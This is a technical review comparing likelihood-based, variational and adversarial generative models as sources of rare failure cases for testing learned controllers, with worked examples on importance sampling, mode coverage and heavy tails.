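# Generative models as sources of rare test cases for learned controllers: likelihood-based, variational and adversarial families compared

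## Why rare controller failures are hard to find, and what a generative model adds

A learned controller is a policy, usually a neural network, that maps observations to actions and is learned through training rather than specified by hand-written rules. Self-driving cars, walking robots and autopilots can all contain one. A good controller seldom fails, so its remaining failures are hard to find by ordinary testing. Engineers therefore look for ways to produce test situations that are unusual but could still occur in use. One way is to sample them from a generative model, a program that learns from examples to produce new examples of the same kind. Generative models differ in their training objective, which affects whether they reproduce rare cases in the data at roughly the right frequency, blur them into more common cases, or drop them.

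### Situations, failures and their probabilities

A situation, written x, is whatever varies from one test run to the next, such as the shape of a road, the starting pose of a robot, or a sequence of sensor errors. For example, *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) tests an F-16's ground-collision autopilot by adding noise to six observations at each of 200 time steps, so one situation is a list of 1,200 numbers. The operating distribution p(x) is the probability distribution of the situations the controller will meet in use. Testers can write it down from expert knowledge or learn it from data (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020, *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*).

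A failure is a run that violates a stated safety requirement, for instance that the car never hits a pedestrian or that a balanced pendulum never tips more than 30 degrees from vertical. The failure probability P(fail) is the chance that a run fails when its situation comes from p(x). Restricting p(x) to the failing situations and rescaling it so that it sums to one gives the failure distribution:

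p(x | fail) = p(x) / P(fail) if x leads to failure, and 0 otherwise.

This formula assumes that x determines the outcome. Failures often form groups that share a cause or occur in similar situations. Each group is called a failure mode. The pendulum has two, because it can fall left or right. A rare event, or tail event, is any situation or failure with very low probability under p(x).

Corso and colleagues divide safety testing into three tasks. Falsification looks for any x that makes the controller fail. Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the failing x with the highest p(x). Failure probability estimation computes P(fail). Falsification alone ignores p(x), so it can return a failure in a situation that would never arise. A useful test case must be valid, meaning that it could occur in the controller's intended use. Falsification methods also tend to settle on a single failure, the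 most likely or the most severe, and leave other failure modes unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues for starting with estimation, because a method that maps where the failures lie and how probable they are also finds individual failures and can identify the most likely one.

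### What random testing costs

The obvious way to estimate P(fail) is to draw situations from p(x), run the controller on each and count the failures. If each trial fails independently with probability r, then n trials all pass with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/r, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So a tester who sees no failures in n trials can claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Medical researchers use the same bound for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives 3/n as the upper 95% limit when none of n patients has the side effect and n is more than 30.

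The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculate that a self-driving fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving by the same hundred cars.

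When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven over 270 million fully autonomous miles by the end of June. A large operator can therefore now drive the required distance, but the bound applies only to one fixed controller and must be established again after every substantial change. Waymo's driving system is already in its sixth generation. The miles also came mostly from carrying passengers, so finding failures this way puts passengers at risk.

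Simulation makes each trial easier to run but doesn't reduce the number of trials needed. To get reference values for their experiments, Delecki and colleagues ran plain random sampling on a simulated lunar lander whose controller misses the landing pad about 5.6 times in ten million. The two billion runs took 520 days of sampling time and must have produced roughly 1,100 failures.

### Learning from weaker versions of the same agent

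In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) showed how much of this effort a tester can avoid, and much later work follows the same pattern. The DeepMind group tested controllers in two simulated domains. In one, a car drives round a track and fails if it hits a wall; x is the shape of the track. In the other, a humanoid body has to stay standing and fails if its head drops below 0.7 metres; x is the starting pose.

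One way to find failures with fewer runs is to train a classifier f(x) that predicts from the situation alone how likely the controller is to fail, and then run the controller only where f is high. Training the classifier requires examples of failure, which a finished controller rarely produces. A typical finished humanoid controller failed once in 110,000 episodes, after a training run of fewer than 300,000, so collecting enough failures would have taken more episodes than training the controller. Uesato and colleagues instead took their examples from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker and fell over often. They recorded the starting situation, the stage of training, the amount of random exploration noise in the agent's actions and whether the episode failed, and fitted the predictor to those records. This works only if weak agents fail in ways related to the failures of the strong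 one. The predictor may be wrong about how often the finished agent fails, as long as it is right about which situations are dangerous, because multiplying f by a constant changes nothing in what follows.

To find a failure, the method draws a batch of situations from p(x), picks the one with the highest f, runs the controller on it, and repeats until a run fails. Each batch has 1,000 situations for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid. The results below are for five agents in each domain, and the episodes and times to first failure are medians.

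| Uesato and colleagues | Random testing | With the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving: episodes to a first failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid: episodes to a first failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Driving: time to a first failure | 2.7 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| Humanoid: time to a first failure | 77 hours | 6 minutes |
| Driving: episodes to estimate the failure rate | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid: episodes to estimate the failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

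These times exclude training the predictor, which took 5 minutes for driving and 70 for the humanoid. Including it, the method was still 27 and 61 times faster, respectively. A simpler method, rerunning every situation in which the agent had failed during training, needed a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure on the humanoid. It found no failures for one of the five agents, presumably because that agent had learned to handle those particular poses but kept the underlying weakness.

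Random testing of the humanoid can also mislead the tester. By the rule above, a tester needs about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure, which is more than all of training took. (An appendix to the paper gives the chance of seeing no failure in 2/r trials as above 50%, but the formula beside it yields about 14%, still a high chance of missing a catastrophic failure.) When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid controller by random testing, 36 never failed, so the test could not distinguish between those 36.

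The last two rows of the table need one more idea. If the tester picks dangerous situations on purpose, the share of runs that fail says nothing directly about the failure rate in use. Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester draws situations x₁, …, xₙ from a proposal distribution q(x), records cᵢ = 1 if run i fails and 0 if it does not, and computes

estimate of P(fail) = (1/n) · Σ cᵢ · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

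The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the importance weight. A failure that is a hundred times more likely under q than in the world counts as a hundredth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as q gives some probability to every situation that can occur and make the controller fail. Even then, a bad choice of q increases the estimate's variance, sometimes so much that the result is misleading for any practical number of runs.

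Uesato and colleagues prove that the proposal that gives the estimate the least variance is proportional to p(x) times the square root of the true failure probability at x. The square root appears because the same situation can end well on one run and badly on the next. They replace the true probability with the learned f and sample by rejection, drawing x from p(x) and keeping it with probability √f(x). The kept situations follow the desired q, and their weights are a constant divided by √f(x). The constant is the average of √f over many draws from p(x), so the method only needs samples from p(x) and never has to compute p(x) itself.

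In the table, an estimate counts as good if it falls within a factor of three of the true rate in 95% of repetitions. Uesato and colleagues take this accuracy as evidence that their method reaches all the failures, since badly undersampling a failure mode would make the estimates erratic. This reasoning holds only for modes that account for much of the failure rate. If the method entirely missed a mode responsible for one failure in a hundred, the estimate would shift by 1%, far inside a factor of three.

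All of this assumes, as the paper states, that drawing situations from p(x) is quick. Finding one humanoid failure took a median of 33 episodes, but each episode required 10,000 candidates, or about 330,000 draws in total. Those draws took almost no time in the experiments, because a procedure with 12 parameters generated the tracks and the starting poses came from 60 million collected by running another trained agent. A company with cars on real roads has only a finite set of recordings, and filtering them can only return situations that have already happened. A generative model trained on the recordings is meant to let the company sample new situations.

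Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a similar need in 2016. He argued that one could in principle rid an agent of catastrophic behaviour by repeatedly searching every possible environment for one that provokes it and training on the results. Because that search is exponentially large, he suggested training an adversary, or red team, to produce such situations instead. He added that a case should count only if the agent's observations in it are plausible, and that he did not expect the approach to work on its own. A model of the operating distribution is one way to measure plausibility.

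### Three jobs for a generative model

Generative models have three roles in controller testing. The literature does not always distinguish these roles, though a model can be good at one and useless at another.

A generative model trained on recorded situations can approximate the operating distribution p(x) and quickly supply samples to methods that need them. Even a perfect model would produce failures only as often as they occur in operation, so it doesn't reduce the number of tests needed to find one unless it is combined with a filter, such as the predictor of Uesato and colleagues. The model's errors also carry over into the estimated failure rate. Importance weights computed with the model's probabilities correct the estimate to the model's distribution rather than the real one, so if the model makes icy bends ten times too rare, failures on icy bends will be ten times too rare in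 the estimate.

A model can serve as the proposal distribution q(x). It should then produce failing situations far more often than they occur in the world, without leaving any out, but it doesn't need to resemble p(x). The tester must also be able to compute the weight p(x)/q(x), at least up to a constant, which is difficult if the model produces samples but no probabilities.

A model can instead represent the failure distribution, so that nearly every sample is a failure and more likely failures appear more often. Delecki and colleagues train a diffusion model to do this. So does *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), which draws over 1,000 failures from the model in each traffic scenario and compares them with failures found by plain random sampling. When the situation fully determines the outcome, the failure distribution is also the best possible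 proposal, because every run fails and every weight equals P(fail). It can't be used directly, since its density depends on the unknown P(fail), but it shows what a proposal should approximate. Failures to train on are again scarce, so Delecki and colleagues start with samples from p(x) and move the model towards failure in stages.

The models come in three families. Models trained by maximum likelihood, such as normalizing flows, compute the probability of a sample, and training adjusts their parameters to make the recorded data as probable as possible. Variational autoencoders turn a random latent vector z into a sample x. They cannot compute the probability of x exactly, so training maximises a lower bound on its logarithm. Generative adversarial networks train a generator against a second network that learns to distinguish generated samples from real ones, and they do not compute the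 probability of a sample. Diffusion models, which build a sample by removing noise in many small steps, developed from the variational approach.

Testers have tried several types of generative models on controllers. Delecki and colleagues cite two methods based on normalizing flows, both of which need a simulator that supplies gradients. They also cite a generative adversarial network that searches for violations of formal safety requirements but targets single failure modes.

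### A situation of one in a million

Suppose that a controller always fails when a particular combination of glare, a wet road and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van occurs, and never fails otherwise. If this combination has probability 10⁻⁶ in the world, P(fail) is also 10⁻⁶, and random testing in the world needs about three million trials for a 95% chance of encountering it.

A generative model used in place of the world can make a rare situation even rarer. If the situation's true probability is 10⁻⁶ and the model gives it 10⁻⁹, a tester needs about three billion samples from the model for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A million samples have only about a one in a thousand chance of including it. A tester who knows the true probability can use the model as a proposal and give the situation an importance weight of 10⁻⁶/10⁻⁹ = 1,000. The estimate is then correct on average,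 but with a million samples it is almost always zero and, very rarely, about a thousand times too high. If a model gives the situation zero probability, no number of samples will produce it and no weight can correct the estimate. A test of practical size is unlikely to distinguish this model from the first, because the first will rarely produce the situation either.

If the proposal instead gives the situation probability 10⁻², the tester will probably encounter it within 300 draws. Each failure then has a weight of 10⁻⁴, so three failures in 300 draws give an estimate equal to the true rate of one in a million.

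The training data may also lack this combination of glare, a wet road and a hidden pedestrian. A log of a million recorded situations has about a 37% chance of not containing it. A model fitted to such a log can give the combination a sensible probability only by generalising from examples in which each condition occurs separately.

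## Models trained by maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood training scores a model by the probability it gives to the recorded data. If the recordings are x₁, …, x_N and the model has density p_θ(x), where θ stands for its adjustable parameters, training looks for the θ that maximises the average log-likelihood:

(1/N) · Σ log p_θ(xᵢ).

With enough recordings, this approaches the average of log p_θ(x) over the operating distribution p(x). Maximising it is then the same as minimising the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

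KL(p ‖ p_θ) = average of log( p(x) / p_θ(x) ) over x drawn from p,

because p(x) doesn't depend on θ. The divergence is zero if the model equals p(x) and positive otherwise, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. A situation that occurs in the world but has very little probability under the model adds a large term to the average. Situations that only the model produces add no term at all. They raise the divergence only because the probability spent on them is missing elsewhere.

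### Mixtures, autoregressive models and flows

This kind of training needs a model whose density a computer can evaluate. The simplest is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped densities:

p_θ(x) = π₁ N(x; μ₁, C₁) + … + πₙ N(x; μₙ, Cₙ).

Here πₖ is the weight of component k, μₖ its centre and Cₖ its covariance, which sets its width and orientation. The usual fitting procedure, expectation-maximisation, computes the probability that each component produced each recording, re-estimates the components using those probabilities as weights, and repeats. The result depends on the starting values.

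An autoregressive model treats a situation as a sequence of numbers and predicts each one from those before it, so that p_θ(x) = p_θ(x₁) · p_θ(x₂ | x₁) · p_θ(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on. A neural network computes the conditional probabilities. Most language models work this way, with pieces of text in place of numbers.

A normalizing flow starts from a random vector z with a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian, and passes it through an invertible, differentiable map T to get x = T(z). The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of x:

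p_θ(x) = p_z(T⁻¹(x)) · |det J(x)|,

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the inverse map T⁻¹. To evaluate it, one runs x backwards through the flow, looks up the density of the resulting z, and multiplies by a factor for how much the map has stretched or squeezed the space around it. If T(z) = 3z in one dimension, for example, the probability in an interval of width 1 spreads over an interval of width 3, so the density at x is a third of the base density at x/3.

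The determinant takes a lot of computation in many dimensions unless the map has a special form. *Marginal Tail-Adaptive Normalizing Flows* (Laszkiewicz, Lederer and Fischer, 2022) describes autoregressive flows in which each coordinate is xⱼ = μⱼ + exp(σⱼ) · zⱼ, where neural networks compute μⱼ and σⱼ from the earlier coordinates of z. The matrix of derivatives is then triangular, so its determinant is the product of its diagonal entries. Stacking several such layers, with the coordinates reordered in between, gives a flexible model. A flow can also be trained against a second network, as in the Flow-GAN experiments.

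Because all these models have a computable density, a tester who has fitted one to driving records can rank failures by probability or use the model as p(x) in an importance weight. Testers also use flows as proposal distributions when estimating failure rates. Although the density is exact for the model, it only approximates the density of real driving situations, and a high value doesn't guarantee that a situation is valid. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) points to earlier experiments in which models trained by likelihood gave higher average likelihood to a different dataset than to test data similar to their training data. A density threshold could therefore let through situations unlike any in the driving records.

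### Does likelihood training cover every mode?

*Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2018) claims that maximum likelihood "disallows mode dropping". The likelihood is a product with one factor for each recording, so a single factor near zero makes the product small. If the model gives zero density to any recording, the log-likelihood is minus infinity.

In the earlier example, glare, a wet road and a hidden pedestrian occur together with probability 10⁻⁶. Suppose that a model gives this combination 10⁻⁹ and gets the relative probabilities of everything else right. The forward KL divergence is

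10⁻⁶ · ln(10⁻⁶/10⁻⁹) + (1 − 10⁻⁶) · ln((1 − 10⁻⁶)/(1 − 10⁻⁹)) ≈ 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ nats.

Making the combination a thousand times too rare lowers the model's expected log-likelihood by about six millionths of a nat. Even if the model gave it a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the reduction would be only about 0.0002 nats. The reduction would be infinite if the probability were exactly zero, but this never happens with a Gaussian mixture or a flow with a Gaussian base, because their densities are positive everywhere. For comparison, *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) reports that the log-likelihoods of different models of small photographs can differ by thousands of nats per image.

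Training uses recorded situations rather than p(x) itself. If a combination of conditions has probability 10⁻⁶ under p(x), a log of 100,000 situations has about a 90% chance of not containing it. In that case, training doesn't penalize the model for leaving the combination out, and any probability the model gives it slightly lowers the likelihood of the recordings. If the combination appears once, its frequency in the log is 10⁻⁵, so a model that reproduces the log makes it ten times too common. Checking the likelihood of held-out recordings reveals the omission only if they contain the combination.

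*Explorative Modeling* (2026) sketches a proof that, for a likelihood objective in which the model proposes several candidates at a time, every optimal model covers every mode. This argument also depends on probability. The penalty for dropping a mode is proportional to the mode's probability, and one step compares this penalty with the possible reduction in loss when the modes have nearly equal probabilities, a condition that rare failures do not meet. Even where the optimum covers a rare mode, finding that mode improves the objective very little when the optimiser works on a finite log.

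A model with too little flexibility can miss modes even at the optimum. *Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage* (2019) gives a one-dimensional example in which a single Gaussian misses small side modes. If the data come from a standard Gaussian plus a mode of probability 10⁻⁶ centred ten standard deviations away, the best single Gaussian by likelihood has a variance of about 1.0001. Its density at the side mode is about 2 × 10⁻²² times its peak, so no practical number of samples would reach that mode.

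*Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage* therefore proposes requiring a lower bound on the generator's density at every point, instead of closeness to the data on average. If the bound is a fixed fraction of the data density p(x), say 1%, no importance weight can exceed 100. Maximum likelihood doesn't guarantee such a bound, because a large error on a rare event barely changes the average log-likelihood.

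*Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) measured errors in models' probability estimates by training two standard kinds of autoregressive network on samples from artificial languages, where the probability of any sequence could be calculated. The models gave too little probability to sequences from the language, and the shortfall was larger for rarer sequences. They also tended to give too much probability to rare ill-formed sequences. A test generator with the same errors would propose too few unusual but possible situations and too many impossible ones.

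### Probability in implausible places

Maximum likelihood is known to put too much probability on invalid cases. Theis and colleagues fitted a single round Gaussian to data with several clusters. Maximum likelihood spread the Gaussian over all the clusters and put much of its probability in the empty space between them. When they minimised the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to the objective of adversarial training, the Gaussian fitted one cluster well and missed the rest.

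The more probability a model places away from the data, the lower the likelihood of the data. *Adaptive Density Estimation for Generative Models* (2019) points out that where this probability goes makes no difference. For a model of road scenes, the likelihood falls by the same amount whether 1% of the probability goes to slightly odd junctions or to cars that float in the air.

A model can put most of its probability on noise and still achieve a log-likelihood close to that of a good model. Theis and colleagues consider a mixture that draws from a good model 1% of the time and from noise the other 99%. Its density is at least a hundredth of the good model's everywhere, so its log-likelihood is lower by at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats, which is negligible for high-dimensional data. As a proposal distribution, the mixture would be wasteful but safe, since no importance weight relative to the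 good model could exceed 100. It would be nearly useless as a source of test cases, because engineers would have to sort the valid failures from a large number of failures on noise.

The same thing happens to a lesser degree in models that fit well. *Testing machine-learned distributions against Monte Carlo data* (2026), a particle physics paper, trained an autoregressive model by likelihood on 20,000 samples from a distribution with two separate peaks. The model reproduced both peaks but added a band of probability connecting them. A flow always leaves some probability connecting the peaks, because a continuous invertible map can stretch the single hump of a Gaussian very thin but cannot split it in two.

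The importance of a bridge depends on what the model is used for. If a tester has fitted the model to failures, such as a pendulum falling left or right, most samples from the bridge are situations in which the pendulum stays up, and running the controller shows this immediately. If the model represents the operating distribution, samples from the bridge may be invalid, and a simulator will usually run them without raising an error.

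### Extreme values

A flow can also model the extreme values of a distribution poorly. Some quantities, including stock returns and flood levels, occasionally take values far beyond their usual range. A random variable X is heavy-tailed if the average of exp(λX) is infinite for every positive λ, which means that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. A Gaussian is light-tailed, while Student's t-distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with a parameter ν called the degrees of freedom, has heavy tails that get heavier as ν decreases.

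A map T is Lipschitz if its slope never exceeds some constant L, so that |T(a) − T(b)| ≤ L · |a − b|. *Tails of Lipschitz Triangular Flows* (Jaini, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2019) proves that no such map can turn a light-tailed distribution into a heavy-tailed one. In one dimension with a Gaussian base, this follows because T(z) is at most |T(0)| + L|z|, so the average of exp(λT(z)) is at most exp(λ|T(0)|) times the average of exp(λL|z|), which is finite.

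The flow can therefore produce far too few rare events. Suppose that T(0) = 0 and L = 3. The flow then produces a value beyond 18 in either direction only when |z| > 6, which happens about twice in a billion draws from a standard Gaussian. A t-distribution with ν = 2 produces such values about three times in a thousand draws. With a larger L, the same shortfall occurs at more extreme values.

Widely used flows satisfy the condition in practice. Some could violate it because their scaling factor contains an exponential, but Jaini and colleagues found that the exponential made training unstable on heavy-tailed data, and that implementations use bounded functions instead. They trained one such flow, Real-NVP, on 10,000 samples from a two-dimensional t-distribution with ν = 2. Their tail coefficient, which is larger for heavier tails, was 0.81 for the target and 0.15 for both the flow's output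 and its Gaussian base. The average log-likelihoods of the test data under the target and the flow differed by only 0.13 nats.

To fix this, they replace the Gaussian base with a t-distribution and learn ν along with the rest of the flow, which raised the output's coefficient to 0.80. However, this base has a single ν for all dimensions, and Laszkiewicz and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a base that is heavy-tailed in every dimension produces an output that is too. Their own method estimates from the data which dimensions are heavy-tailed, gives each of those its own t-distribution and the others a Gaussian, and restricts how the layers mix the two groups.

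An experiment tested this on eight-dimensional data with one heavy-tailed dimension. Tail error was the gap between data and model in the average size of values beyond a high quantile. It was 29.6 with a Gaussian base, 4.2 with a single shared ν and 2.9 with a separate base for each dimension. The average test losses, in the same order, were 10.25, 10.15 and 10.11 nats, so a tenfold difference in tail error corresponded to a difference of only 0.14 nats in loss. With four heavy-tailed dimensions, the shared ν gave a smaller tail error than the separate bases (4.4 against 6.7), although the separate bases still had the lower loss.

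*Flexible Tails for Normalizing Flows* (Hickling and Prangle, 2024) argues that a heavy-tailed base feeds extreme values into the neural networks inside the flow, which train badly on such inputs. In its experiment, small networks were trained to predict a quantity equal to one of 100 inputs plus noise. The best possible mean squared error was 1. With nearly Gaussian inputs (ν = 30), the median error was at most 1.15. With very heavy-tailed inputs (ν = 1), it was 336 for one type of network and about 100,000 for the other.

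They keep the Gaussian base and add a final layer that stretches each coordinate:

R(z) = μ + σ · (s/λ) · [erfc(|z|/√2)^(−λ) − 1],

where s is the sign of z, μ and σ set location and scale, and λ sets the heaviness of the tail, separately for positive and negative values. The erfc term is the probability that a standard Gaussian lands further from zero than z. With μ = 0, σ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the layer turns a one-in-a-thousand input of 3.3 into about 61 and a one-in-a-million input of 4.9 into about 2,000. The networks before the layer handle only moderate numbers.

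The table gives their test losses per dimension on 50-dimensional synthetic data, where lower is better. The t-distribution base and the tail layer in these rows have the correct tail weights built in.

| Hickling and Prangle | ν = 0.5 | ν = 1 | ν = 2 | ν = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian base | did not converge | did not converge | 2.02 | 1.47 |
| t-distribution base | 5.22 | 2.62 | 1.98 | 1.47 |
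| Gaussian base with tail layer | 3.68 | 2.54 | 1.98 | 1.47 |

The tail layer clearly helps only when tails are very heavy, so a tester whose disturbances are close to Gaussian has little to gain from it. It also works on one coordinate at a time. Neither Hickling and Prangle nor Laszkiewicz and colleagues explicitly model tail dependence, the tendency of several quantities to be extreme together. A controller that can handle a strong gust or a large sensor error alone may still fail when both occur at once, and a flow with the right tail in each coordinate can still misestimate how often they occur together.

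### A Gaussian mixture fitted to a braking controller's failures

*Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers* (Vardhan and Sztipanovits, 2022) fits a model to failures instead of to the operating distribution. The controller has to brake a simulated car for an obstacle 100 metres ahead. In the simpler of two scenarios, only the initial speed varies. In the other, the road also has a patch whose friction, size and location vary.

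As in the work of Uesato and colleagues, the examples of failure came from the controller's own training. Vardhan and Sztipanovits kept the last 300 of 5,000 training episodes in the simpler scenario and the last 5,000 of 15,000 in the other. They fitted a Gaussian mixture to the situations that had led to failure, using two components for the simpler scenario and three for the other. To test the finished controller, they sampled situations from the mixture until the controller failed. For comparison, they trained a failure predictor on the same episodes and used it to run Uesato and colleagues' search.

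In ten searches with the friction patch, the mixture needed an average of 6 episodes to find a failure, the predictor 24 and random testing 30,298. (The paper's text credits the predictor with the 6, but its table gives that figure to the mixture.) One unlucky random search of 131,188 episodes accounts for over 40% of the random total. A longer comparison, over 100 failures per method, gave these averages:

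| Vardhan and Sztipanovits: episodes per failure | Random testing | Predictor | Mixture | Mixture and predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed only | 10,738 | 6 | 3,991 | 3 |
| Speed and friction patch | 22,252 | 36 | 4 | 5 |

The mixture beat the predictor with the friction patch but was hundreds of times slower when only speed varied. Vardhan and Sztipanovits attribute the slower search to failures recorded in training that lay far from those of the finished controller. A mixture samples mostly near recorded failures, so it performs badly when the finished controller fails elsewhere. A predictor scores fresh draws from p(x), so it can still identify likely failures if the risk keeps rising beyond the recorded ones. The combined method alternates between the two and adds the failures the predictor finds to the mixture's data, which corrects the mixture as the search goes on.

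These figures measure how quickly each method finds a failure. They don't show whether the 100 failures differ, so a mixture that repeatedly sampled one failure mode could score as well as one that sampled them all. Vardhan and Sztipanovits don't use importance weights or estimate the controller's failure rate.

### A flow fitted to very few failures

*Rare event modeling with self-regularized normalizing flows* (Dawson, Li and colleagues, 2025) deals with the case where only a handful of failures have been recorded in operation and there is no way to generate more. It uses a flow to model the distribution of the hidden conditions behind those failures, such as how an aircraft with a disabled control surface responds to commands. Because nobody observes these conditions, the flow can't train on their likelihood. Instead, it maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which never exceeds the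 log-likelihood of the observations.

The change of objective affects coverage. Hickling and Prangle note that this kind of fit minimises the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped, so the average is over the model's samples instead of the data. If the flow never samples a set of hidden conditions, that set adds nothing to the average, and the objective lacks even the weak penalty that forward KL gives for missing rare modes.

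With so few failures, overfitting is the main danger. Dawson and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model fitted by likelihood to a few widely spaced points puts a narrow spike of probability density on each one. Averaging many models, each trained on a random resample of the points, gives the same spikes in the limit. A common alternative penalises the failure model for departing from a model of normal operation, but someone has to choose the strength of the penalty, and too strong a penalty hides the failure.

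Their method, CalNF, trains a single flow that takes a label as an extra input:

1. Draw five random resamples of the failure data, with replacement, and give each its own label. Normal data get the label zero.
2. Train the flow on all of these together, with a penalty for differences between the distributions it learns for the five resamples.
3. During training, also adjust a further label so that the flow fits the whole failure set as well as possible. The flow with this label is the failure model.

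All the labels share one network, so the normal data help train the failure model. Dawson and colleagues also prove that the distance between the normal and failure distributions is at most the size of the final label times a constant that depends on the flow.

The table compares CalNF with an ensemble of five flows and with flows penalised for departing from the normal distribution, using either KL or Wasserstein distance (a measure of how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another). Scores are the average ELBO per dimension on unseen failures over four training runs, where higher is better. For the penalised flows, the table gives the best of three penalty strengths. The seismic and air traffic scores are on a different scale, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

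| Task in Dawson and colleagues | Normal / failure data | KL penalty | Wasserstein penalty | Ensemble | CalNF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional toy problem | 1,000 / 20 points | −1.04 | −1.67 | −0.84 | −0.90 |
| Seismic imaging | 100 / 4 measurements | 44.7 | 36.7 | 46.1 | 46.4 |
| Drone with a disabled control surface | 2,235 / 58 points | 3.26 | −1.54 | 6.65 | 7.55 |
| Airline network | 9 / 4 days | −2.23 | −5.80 | −2.23 | −2.11 |

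The 58 failure points for the drone come from a single flight. The ensemble scored slightly higher than CalNF (calibrated normalizing flows) on the toy problem, although Dawson and colleagues write that CalNF did best on every problem. That difference and CalNF's lead on seismic imaging are both within the variation between runs. An ensemble trained without normal data also scored slightly above CalNF on the airline network, at −2.07. When Dawson and colleagues removed parts of the method, training on resamples mattered most. Without it, the drone score fell from 6.95 to −3.65 in that set of runs. Holding the final label fixed instead of adjusting it raised the drone score to 7.86. The evidence for resampling with a shared network is therefore better than the evidence for the adjusted label that gives the method its name.

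The airline network belongs to Southwest Airlines, which cancelled more than 16,000 flights in December 2022. CalNF, fitted to the first four days of the disruption, inferred a growing shortage of aircraft at Las Vegas, Dallas and Phoenix, although Las Vegas and Phoenix had no severe weather. Dawson and colleagues suggest sampling disrupted conditions from the model to stress-test new schedules, but they don't run such a test. The method doesn't estimate how often failures occur. It also relies on failures sharing some structure with normal operation, and its performance on the toy problem fell sharply once the failure set was smaller than 2% of the normal one.

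## Variational autoencoders

Training a variational autoencoder (VAE) maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO) instead of the log-likelihood. For a rare situation, the bound can be far below the log-likelihood with almost no effect on training. Testers still use VAEs, largely because a VAE represents each situation as a short list of numbers, which they can search for failures.

### Encoder, decoder and bound

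Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, assume that each recording arises in two steps. A latent vector z comes from a simple prior distribution p(z), usually a standard Gaussian. A situation x then comes from a distribution p_θ(x | z) that depends on z. A neural network called the decoder computes this second distribution, which for continuous data is usually a Gaussian centred on the network's output d(z). The density of a situation is an average over all latent vectors:

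p_θ(x) = ∫ p_θ(x | z) p(z) dz.

This integral has no closed form when the decoder is a neural network. In a flow, each x corresponds to exactly one z, but here many values of z could have produced the same x. The distribution over those values, p_θ(z | x), is the true posterior, and computing it would require the same integral, p_θ(x). A second network, the encoder, therefore approximates the posterior with a Gaussian q_φ(z | x), whose mean and variance it computes from x.

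The bound follows from the identity p_θ(x) = p_θ(x, z) / p_θ(z | x), which holds for every z, with p_θ(x, z) = p_θ(x | z) p(z). Taking logarithms, adding and subtracting log q_φ(z | x), and averaging over z drawn from the encoder gives

log p_θ(x) = average of log( p_θ(x, z) / q_φ(z | x) ) + average of log( q_φ(z | x) / p_θ(z | x) ).

The first average is the ELBO. The second is KL(q_φ(z | x) ‖ p_θ(z | x)), the divergence from the encoder's posterior to the true one. This divergence is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds the log-likelihood, and the gap between them equals the divergence. As *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) points out, the divergence therefore measures both the encoder's error and the looseness of the bound.

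The ELBO can also be written as

ELBO(x) = average of log p_θ(x | z) − KL(q_φ(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term is high when the decoder reconstructs x well from its encoding. The second keeps encodings close to the prior, so that a tester can generate new situations by drawing z from p(z) and decoding it.

Yang (2022), in *Training Latent Variable Models with Auto-encoding Variational Bayes*, treats the encoder and decoder updates as approximations to the two steps of expectation-maximisation. In a Gaussian mixture, the step that assigns recordings to components is exact for every recording. A VAE instead uses one encoder network for all recordings, and its approximation can be good for some and poor for others.

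### What the gap costs on a rare event

Suppose that the gap between the log-likelihood and the ELBO is 5 nats for the combination of glare, a wet road and a hidden pedestrian, which has probability 10⁻⁶, and zero for everything else. The average ELBO is then only 5 × 10⁻⁶ nats below the average log-likelihood. Training barely corrects this error, since a tiny improvement on ordinary traffic raises the average ELBO more. As with maximum likelihood, the penalty for making the combination too rare is also weak, so a VAE can make both errors with little effect on its average ELBO.

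If a tester uses the ELBO in place of log p_θ(x), the gap of 5 nats makes the combination's estimated density too low by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. If the VAE represents the operating distribution, the combination's contribution to the estimated failure rate is too low by the same factor.

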